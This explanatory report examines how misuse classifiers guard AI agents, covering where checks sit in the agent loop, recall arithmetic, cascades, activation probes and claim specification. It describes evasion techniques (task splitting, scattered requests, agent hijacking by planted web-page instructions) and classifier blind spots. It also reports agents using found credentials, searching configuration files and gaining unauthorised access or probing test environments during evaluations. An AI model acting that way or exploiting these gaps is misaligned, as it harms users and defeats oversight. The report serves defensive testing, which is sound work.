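# Coverage and testing of misuse classifiers for AI agents

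## What a misuse classifier does, and what changes when the model is an agent

A misuse classifier is a program, separate from the AI model it guards, that scores an AI system's inputs and outputs for prohibited use and can trigger a block or a flag when the score is high. Some misuse classifiers read text, some read the actions a model tries to take, and some read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around Fable 5, one of the company's Claude models, as smaller AI systems that detect harmful output and requests for restricted biology work. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on classifiers for Google's models, separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, the most capable systems available.

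Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that papers on guard models (ready-made misuse classifiers, many of them free to download) report accuracy over single prompts and responses. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results, and one run can involve dozens of commands, web pages and messages. High accuracy on single prompts may therefore be weak evidence that the same classifier would stop an agent halfway through a harmful job.

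### Classifiers, refusals and access controls

An AI system may turn down a request because a classifier blocked it or because the developer trained the model itself to refuse such requests. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, categorizes trained refusals as "behavioral alignment" and classifiers as "detection and intervention". Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo the refusals. A developer can update or recalibrate an external classifier without changing the model, a practical advantage noted in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open classifier from the company Astroware AI.

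Access controls determine who may use a model, which capabilities they can use, and what the model may access while it works. They include identity checks and sandboxes, which are closed environments with limited access to networks and files. OpenAI runs a reviewed access programme for security professionals, which OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* distinguishes from the automated safeguards. Approval determines which model a customer can use, but the customer must still check the actions its own software takes.

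A test can easily confuse a classifier block with a refusal by the model. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain to Anthropic's customers that both return the same stop reason, "refusal". A separate field names the classifier that fired, but it can be empty. A tester who only counts refusals therefore measures the classifier and the model together. Testers can also wrongly credit the classifier with refusals that came from the model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training of the model, so the figure is not evidence about the classifiers around it.

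### What can follow a positive score

The developer decides what a high score triggers. The simplest option is a block, where the user gets an error or a notice instead of an answer, sometimes after part of the answer has already appeared. The developer can also hand the request to a weaker model. Under the default settings described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a request that trips the Fable 5 classifiers can go to Opus 5 if it concerns biology and to Opus 4.8 if it concerns offensive hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding product, which reroutes high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. A handover protects only to the extent that the weaker model is less able to help, which needs separate testing.

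A flag may also delay a request or lead to further review. OpenAI tells users on a help page that some requests wait for an additional automated check, and that seeing a notice about this does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Flags can also go to human reviewers. A user who is flagged repeatedly can temporarily lose access, and a business that does not distinguish its end users in the traffic it sends to OpenAI can lose access for the whole organisation. The Frontier Model Forum lists escalation to law enforcement for severe cases.

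An intermediate option with agents is to refuse one action and let the run continue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers replace the human who would otherwise approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives a reason with each denial and looks for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in all, the agent stops and a human takes over. Bricken and colleagues warn that in sessions with several agents, only the agent that received a block moves to the weaker model, while the others continue the project with the strong one.

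Only some of these consequences count as prevention, meaning they block the harmful step before it takes effect. Suspending an account the next morning counts as detection because the first attempt has already gone through, though it may help a good deal against the next one.

### One task through the loop

Pramod and colleagues describe an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a page, send a message or otherwise act outside the conversation. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then reads again. The full ordered record of one run is called its trajectory.

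In a harmless, made-up example, a choir secretary asks an agent to move Thursday's rehearsal to a free evening next week and tell the members.

1. The instruction arrives. A classifier can read it before the model does.
2. The model writes a short plan: check the hall, check the calendar, write to the members. A classifier can read this output as it appears, and an activation probe (a small classifier on the model's internal activations) can run at the same time.
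3. The model issues a tool call to open the hall's booking page. A classifier can read the call before the software executes it.
4. The text of the page comes back as a tool result. A classifier can read it before it enters the model's context.
5. The loop repeats for the calendar and then for the email to forty members, with the same reading points each time.
6. The agent reports that it has finished. A classifier can read the whole trajectory now, or could have read the trajectory so far at any earlier step.

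Existing systems differ a lot in which of these points they check. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers only the classification of user prompts, so in the choir's case it would read the secretary's first message and miss everything after it. The checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, and Anthropic warns users that text they never typed can therefore cause a block. In auto mode, one classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and a separate probe scans the tool results. Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project folder from the tool-call classifier.

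### Score, threshold and the counts that matter

Most classifiers produce a score, which is higher for more suspicious cases. The system blocks or flags any case that scores above a threshold. Once the threshold is set, every case falls into one of four categories. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 agent runs, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
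| Harmful runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate runs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the classifier wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 80 of 179, or about 45%.

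Precision also depends on how common misuse is. If only 10 of the 10,000 runs were harmful, the same classifier would catch 8 of them and still flag about 100 legitimate runs. Precision would drop to roughly 7%, even though recall and the false-positive rate would be unchanged. Misuse is rare in real traffic but common in test sets, so Pramod and colleagues avoid summary measures that change with the share of harmful runs and report recall at a false-positive rate capped at 10%.

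Reducing a classifier's false alarms tends to lower its recall, as auto mode shows. Its fast first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first one flagged, cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the figure is imprecise, though cases from real sessions are hard to find and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. These rates are also per action, so a long task with many actions has a higher chance of at least one false alarm.

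Recall measures performance only on the cases someone gave the classifier. Coverage is broader, because it measures how much of the misuse named in a claim the deployed system would see, recognise and stop in time. A classifier with 95% recall on tool calls has no coverage of harm done through calls that never reach it.

### Three sources of harm

The choir's agent could do damage in three ways. In directed misuse, the user intends harm, as when the secretary tells the agent to write to the members in the name of their bank and collect their passwords. In hijacking, the secretary is honest, but someone has planted an instruction on the hall's web page for the agent to send the membership list to an outside address. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces this weakness to agents taking in trusted instructions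 and untrusted data as a single input. In overreach, nobody is hostile, but the agent finds the hall full and uses an administrator's password it came across in a file to cancel another group's booking. Anthropic records a milder real case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking.

Developers build misuse classifiers for directed misuse. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) defines misuse classifiers as detecting harmful intent in the user, and "AI control" monitors as flagging dangerous actions by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Astra. It treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to harm, and it watches for unauthorised actions with a separate monitor on the model's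 reasoning and actions.

A misuse classifier can sometimes catch hijacking or overreach too, depending on what the agent produces along the way. If an agent writes code to break into a server, the code looks the same whoever wanted it, so a classifier for offensive hacking can recognise it. OpenAI believes, after retrospective testing, that its production safeguards of the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which agents running a cyber evaluation compromised another company's systems. That belief may rest partly on this kind of detection, but OpenAI does not say when making this claim which safeguard would have prevented the incident.

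The stolen membership list is a harder case. An email with forty names attached contains nothing about weapons or malware, and it would be fine if the secretary had asked for it. It is harmful because it goes against the user's wishes, which a classifier trained on forbidden subjects is not trained to detect. This mismatch is difficult even for a classifier designed to detect it. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

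Pramod and colleagues measured the gap by assembling about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and prompting language models to give each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. One version of the monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks. The other read the same conversation but judged only the agent's current action. They compared the versions by AUC, the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is chance. On harmful projects that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, the version that judged intent scored 0.960 and the version that judged the action scored 0.952. On hijacking, they scored 0.521 and 0.985 respectively.

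That collapse is partly a result of the experiment's design. In the hijacking set's legitimate transcripts, the agent met the same hostile text and ignored it, so a monitor that reacts to the text alone can't tell them from the hijacked ones. Monitors face the same problem in deployment, where agents will encounter hostile text and what matters is whether they obey it. The more serious limitations are that one model wrote all the completions and simulated the tool results, and that the experiment tested only prompted monitors and guard models, not any developer's production classifier. The experiment is decent evidence that what a classifier is asked to judge matters as much as what it can read, but it does not give a recall figure for any commercial system.

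### Why agents make the problem harder

In a chat, the harmful thing is usually a piece of text, which a classifier can read directly. An agent causes harm through the effects of its tool calls, and a command used for maintenance on one machine can be sabotage on another. Single steps also tend to look ordinary. The harmful projects in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues each consist of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and are designed so that no single request achieves the goal. The Frontier Model Forum names this pattern, called task splitting, as a known weakness of classifiers that work by prompting a language model.

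Letting the classifier read everything takes more computing time and does not always help. When Anthropic also gave its auto mode classifier the agent's own messages and the tool results, it performed worse on overeager actions. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and limits how much the agent's framing influences the verdict. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Old content in a long context can also cause repeated blocks. Bricken and colleagues write that after a block on Fable 5, resubmitting the request to the same model only produces another block, because the offending content is still in the history.

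A classifier has less time to prevent harm when the model is an agent. A chatbot's answer can do harm only after a person reads it and acts on it, but an agent's software can execute a tool call as soon as the model issues it. Human approval offers limited protection, since users of Claude Code accept 93% of approval prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on several plans the classifier now approves actions unless it gets stuck. In one of the benchmark's transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 could have protected the victims, but Pramod and colleagues count a flag at message 71 as too late because nobody can retrieve the data.

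## Designing the classifier and placing it in the agent's loop

A classifier could have stopped the phishing run at message 25 only if its developer had trained it to recognise phishing, given it access to the agent's output, and made the surrounding software wait for the verdict. Developers make these choices separately, and a weakness in one can undermine the others. They usually start with a written policy, because it determines what the training examples look like.

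### From a written policy to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method behind Anthropic's classifiers. It uses a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The example for chemical weapons prohibits acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, among other things, but permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the rules about permitted content essential for limiting wrongful refusals. Better handling of harmless requests can make a large difference. Anthropic says that an August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, which helps with everyday health and educational questions, cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its testing.

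The constitution then guides the generation of training data. A "helpful-only" model, one that Anthropic has not trained to refuse, writes requests for every harmful and harmless category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any refusals. The team varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques, and prompts a model to invent further attacks. To reduce false alarms, they add harmless material collected from contractors. They then fine-tune language models on the labelled examples. They had first tried prompted classifiers, but fine-tuning let them fix weaknesses systematically and allowed smaller, cheaper classifiers.

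When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new data. But the classifier learns the policy only as well as the examples cover it. The method Sharma and colleagues describe produces requests and answers, so a developer who wants to catch a harmful series of shell commands would have to generate examples of those too.

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea with finer categories. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart that uses the same vocabulary for a different purpose. "Accelerant", for instance, appears both in requests for help with arson and in questions about fire investigation. This pairing should stop the classifier from treating certain words as proof of bad intent. Of the roughly 1.26 million training records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary requests.

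This worked much less well in some languages than in others. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 16.2% in the European and Semitic group. Astroware AI blames thin coverage, saying that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful training examples. But in its own breakdown, the harmful share is higher for Indic languages (28.7%) than for the European and Semitic group (26.7%). The cause is therefore unclear, but a buyer with users in India has good reason to test Indic languages separately.

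The policy also determines what counts as a miss. HaloGuard's smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on public English benchmarks. Astroware, which makes HaloGuard, reviewed 1,420 errors from its benchmark runs against its own constitution and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in just over half of them. One prompt labelled harmful was "Write a plan for world domination". After the corrections, the miss rate fell to 3.1%. Some of those labels do look wrong, but Astroware was judging its own product's errors by its own rules, so the uncorrected figure is safer for comparisons with other classifiers.

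### Reading the prompt, the answer or both

Sharma and colleagues used an input classifier, which reads the whole prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier, which reads the answer. They also trained the input classifier to block prompts that define a code for the model to answer in, because the output classifier would not have the key.

Chat users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. It therefore produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the training minimises

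L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p_t is the estimate after t tokens and BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier close to a normal language model, and λ sets its weight. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer. Because nobody can take back a decision to stop, Sharma and colleagues also considered using the highest score so far as the estimate, and found that this improved performance.

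The software also has to stop the output once the classifier flags it. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. That may be a paragraph in a chat, but it would often be enough for an agent to issue a complete command.

With an improved version of the pair, the guarded system refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Adding the pair also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

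Classifying inputs and outputs separately lets some attacks through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or get an answer in substitute terms that meant nothing without the prompt. Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the conversation that led to it.

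The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. The system stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. Context helps because a model often has to put the scattered pieces back together to answer, and because the prompt explains the substitute terms. Anthropic gave its existing input classifier the output to read as well, which required no special training method.

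An exchange classifier suits agents better than separate input and output classifiers, because an agent's command may make sense only alongside the request and earlier results. This advantage depends on how much of the conversation the developer gives the classifier. If the developer leaves out tool results, a command that follows an instruction on a malicious web page may appear to have no cause.

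### The arithmetic of a cascade

Reading everything with a larger classifier is expensive: the exchange classifier cost 50% more than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the cheap stage costs c1 per exchange, the expensive stage costs c2, and a share f goes on to the expensive stage, the average cost is

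C = c1 + f·c2.

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c2 to 1 gives C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share they report. At these costs, the cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on everything as long as f stays below two thirds.

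They also report that the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, and that updating the second-stage model alone cut the cost threefold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula gives 2.3. Rounding explains at most part of the difference, and the paper does not break the costs down further. By either figure, the more efficient second-stage model saved more than the cascade.

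The saving comes with a limit on recall. Suppose the first stage passes on a share r1 of harmful exchanges, and the second stage catches a share r2 of those it receives. The recall of the cascade is

R = r1 × r2.

If the first stage catches 95% of misuse (r1) and the second catches 90% of the misuse passed to it (r2), the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 95%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, since a false alarm there uses some computing time but does not by itself inconvenience the user. Cunningham and colleagues chose a first threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards).

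Anyone judging a cascade should therefore ask for the first stage's recall on the kind of misuse in question, because the second stage's results cover only the cases passed on to it. This matters especially for task splitting. If the first stage scores every request as ordinary, the better classifier in the second stage never receives any of them, even if it could have detected the misuse from the whole project.

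### Probes and the weighted ensemble

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with an activation probe. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so a probe needs only a small calculation on top. Theirs is linear: it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability,

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, W contains the weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number inside the brackets is called a logit. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

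Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe gives a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that begin with the same harmless page, after which one turns harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the two labels would pull the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared page. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

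- They average the logit over 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. In deployment they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.
- They weight the loss at each token by w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ), where z_t is the averaged logit, the sum runs over all scored tokens s, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for very little, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty.

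In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Every conversation in the test was cut to 20,000 tokens, and an agent can go well beyond that by reading a few large files.

The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

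Their production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the system calls a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted ensemble of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined logit is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or a probability of about 77%. In an ordinary cascade, the second stage alone would have cleared this exchange, but here a high probe score can outweigh it. The probe still limits recall, because the classifier receives only what the probe passes on.

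The probe passed about 5.5% of live traffic to the next stage. It uses almost no compute itself, so the cascade formula gives C = 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. On their test data, they had found a hundredfold reduction compared with running the small classifier on everything. The equivalent reduction in production, at 5.5%, is about eighteenfold.

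### What the changes achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions on compute use, refusals and resistance to attack. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
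|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with ensemble | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less compute, but how much less depends on the baseline. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares it with the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold.

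The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's newer implementation of the older design. The paper instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it is on a like-for-like basis. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

The evidence on robustness is the weakest of the three. According to the introduction, the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but the published counts give 2.1. More importantly, the counts are tiny. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, and every query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. For the final system compared with the older pair,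 it would be about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards between tests. A classifier that reads the whole exchange is probably harder to fool, since there is a plausible mechanism and the results favour it, but the data in the table are not enough to establish how much harder.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. If it is, the content goes to a second classifier that uses more compute, according to the GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote.

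Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack. A topic filter can forward a harmful request to the second stage even when the request has a convincing cover story, provided the subject remains visible. But it also forwards every legitimate biology question, so f is at least the share of traffic about biology, and a biologist's experience depends almost entirely on the second stage's accuracy.

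This arrangement is harder to use for detecting hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common defensive security requests and look somewhat like ordinary programming. A topic filter in front of a coding agent might therefore send much of its traffic on for further checking and save little. A narrower filter would save more but might miss ordinary-looking steps in an attack.

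### Google's probes and the problem of long contexts

To detect attacks of this kind, Google DeepMind researchers built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because long ones take more computing resources, and then tested them on very long ones. The long attacks placed a harmful request before, between or after large code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

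| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Flagged harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Same attention training, but highest-scoring tokens decide | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
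| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores can hide harmful content in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (500 − 450)/500 = +0.1, which just triggers an alarm if the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 50 harmful tokens, the average is almost −1, so there is no alarm. An attention probe learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh them.

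Using the highest score solves that problem, but a very long prompt is much more likely to contain a harmless token with an unusually high score, which explains why that version flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average, so a harmful passage can stand out without a single token deciding the result. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

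These percentages depend on the threshold, which the team chose by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A developer who cared more about misses could choose a lower threshold and accept more interruptions.

The finding matters for agents because their context fills up with files, logs and web pages, and the harmful part may be only a few lines. However, the preferred probe missed about a quarter of the synthetic multi-turn conversations, in which malicious intent emerges gradually, as it can in agent work. The study covers only inputs, and the team did not test whether a probe could flag a run partway through.

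Anthropic's production probe might handle long inputs better than a simple average, since it scores continuously and smooths over neighbouring tokens. It also reads every layer, a variant that Google's researchers did not test. But Anthropic's published probe comparison stops at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the probe does better on longer inputs. A developer who claims protection for long-running agents should show results at the lengths those agents reach.

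Google's team also combined a probe with a language model, though slightly differently from Anthropic. The probe clears cases with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini, so it can block a case without Gemini reviewing it. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Recall is also limited here because Gemini never reviews an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

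### Checks before a tool call runs

An accurate classifier can still flag misuse too late to stop it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in agents, separates checks made before an action, monitoring during a run, and inspection afterwards. Only a check before the action is certain to come early enough to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier in this position. The company built it after its models, running without their cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. If it flags any of these, the system blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

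This classifier targets the model's own behaviour in tests, not misuse by customers, and Anthropic gives no recall or false-positive rate for it. The same placement would suit a misuse classifier equally well. A tool call is also easier to block in time than a streamed answer, because the software can hold the complete call until the classifier has assessed it, whereas a chat user may already have read the beginning of an answer when the classifier stops it.

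The developer must decide what the checker reads along with the call. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the call, the tool's specification and notes on its effects. It does not receive the model's reasoning or the text of any "skills" (reusable instructions) that the agent has retrieved. In a run of 60 steps, the checker would receive the request and the recent steps but could miss a crucial step from the middle. If a harmful instruction came from a retrieved skill, the checker would have to detect it from its effect on the agent's actions.

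Some checkers rely partly on fixed rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines 170 rules with a tracker that compares the order of actions with seven known attack patterns, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it out. A language model can examine ambiguous cases. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but this tracker can recognise only sequences that someone has already described. Yang reports 96.7% accuracy on 630 scenarios, but measured it after patching the rules and does not present it as a result on unseen cases. LlamaFirewall, a toolkit described in *guardscope* (2026), combines a jailbreak detector, a detector that compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

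The response to a blocked call depends on the problem the check is meant to solve. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check can return corrective feedback, such as a note that the call lacks a user ID, and the agent may then try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. This makes sense for honest mistakes. If the user is malicious, detailed feedback could help the next attempt get through, so ending the run is safer, although it disrupts wrongly flagged users more. Anthropic faced a related problem in training, where it modified its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

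The classifier can also crash or take too long. The system in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* blocks the call when this happens, and Yang's system sends it for review. A system that lets the call through would keep working during an outage, but without protection. Testers should disconnect the classifier and see what the agent can still do, because ordinary accuracy tests don't show what happens when the classifier fails.

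Checking every call slows the agent down. For example, if each check took half a second, a run of 60 calls would take 30 seconds longer. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares a trained guard model, which gives a verdict directly, with AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and performed substantially worse. At that ratio, the delay in the example would grow from 30 seconds to four minutes.

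*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids the repeated delay by issuing its verdict once, just before the agent delivers its final reply. The guard can then use the whole run, including tool calls and results, so it has more context than a check halfway through. It can block a harmful report before it reaches the user, but it can only detect earlier actions with outside effects, such as deleting a file or sending an email, not undo them. A sensible compromise would be to check consequential calls before they run and review the full trajectory at the end. The developer would first have to decide which calls are consequential, though, and a harmful call can look ordinary, as with the choir's membership list.

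### The limits of screening only the prompt

HaloGuard runs at the opposite end of the loop, before the model has done anything. This is the most efficient place to stop an openly harmful request, such as one for a phishing campaign, because a block here prevents all the later steps. However, the prompt may contain very little of the eventual harm, as *HaloGuard 1.0* openly acknowledges. A prompt that passes can still lead to a harmful answer, and a safe prompt can become unsafe once the agent combines it with a tool result, a retrieved document or earlier turns.

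HaloGuard cannot catch an agent being hijacked by a web page it opens later, or exceeding its authority with a password it finds along the way. The technical report therefore says to treat its benchmark scores as measurements of prompt moderation, not as evidence that an agent is safe from end to end. But the report opens with the risks of agents and says that its continuous red-teaming covers agentic attacks, so a buyer who read only the opening could easily assume broader protection.

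Length is a problem even within the prompt. HaloGuard was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. For longer text, it can divide the input into overlapping windows, classify each one, and flag the whole input if any window looks unsafe. Windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048 would cover a 10,000-token document in about four passes. This method finds a harmful paragraph in a long file. Astroware says it also catches requests spread across the text, but it can do so only when enough of the request falls within one window. If the pieces are further apart and each looks innocent, every window will pass, because the procedure never combines the pieces.

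## Comparing the claimed protection with what was tested and what is switched on

Astroware limits its claim for HaloGuard to prompts, which makes it more specific than a claim like "our safeguards block cyber misuse." The broader claim leaves open what counts as misuse, which customers are covered, and what "block" means when an agent is forty steps into a job. Almost any test result would be compatible with it, so a tester has to make it more specific before testing it.

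### Writing a claim that could turn out false

The word "safeguards" is ambiguous. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI survey by Duan, Kara and colleagues, describes five practices that developers rely on. Filtering the training data and further training afterwards both change the model. Pre-deployment evaluations inform the decision to release it, and monitoring and access control apply once people are using it. A misuse classifier fits best under monitoring. A developer could call a product safeguarded because of any of the five, so a claim about a classifier should name the classifier.

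The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. A question-and-answer test covers only the information, not the actions. The institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, offers five principles that form a step-by-step evaluation plan. Its premise is that clear problem statements have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and should do so here.

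*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a more formal method, the safety case, which is a structured justification that a system is safe in a given operating environment. The developer breaks broad claims into smaller ones that can be tested, guided by expert review and threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how). The example's main claim is that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold.

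For an invented coding agent, the sentence about cyber misuse might become:

> From 1 October 2026, cyber classifier 4.2 at threshold 0.7 blocks at least 90% of runs in which the user directs the agent to break into a system without its owner's permission. The block comes before the agent's first action on that system. This protection applies to customers without special access who use the desktop app or the API in English or Spanish, with the shell, browser and email tools.

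This wording is clumsy, but each detail is there because changing it could change the result. HaloGuard's false alarms in Indic languages show how much the language can matter. A classifier trained on shell commands may miss the same attack when it is carried out through a series of clicks in a browser. The word "directs" excludes hijacking and overreach, which would need separate claims.

The claim then breaks down into parts that need different evidence:

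1. Every request from these products reaches version 4.2, running at 0.7. Production settings and logs can show this.
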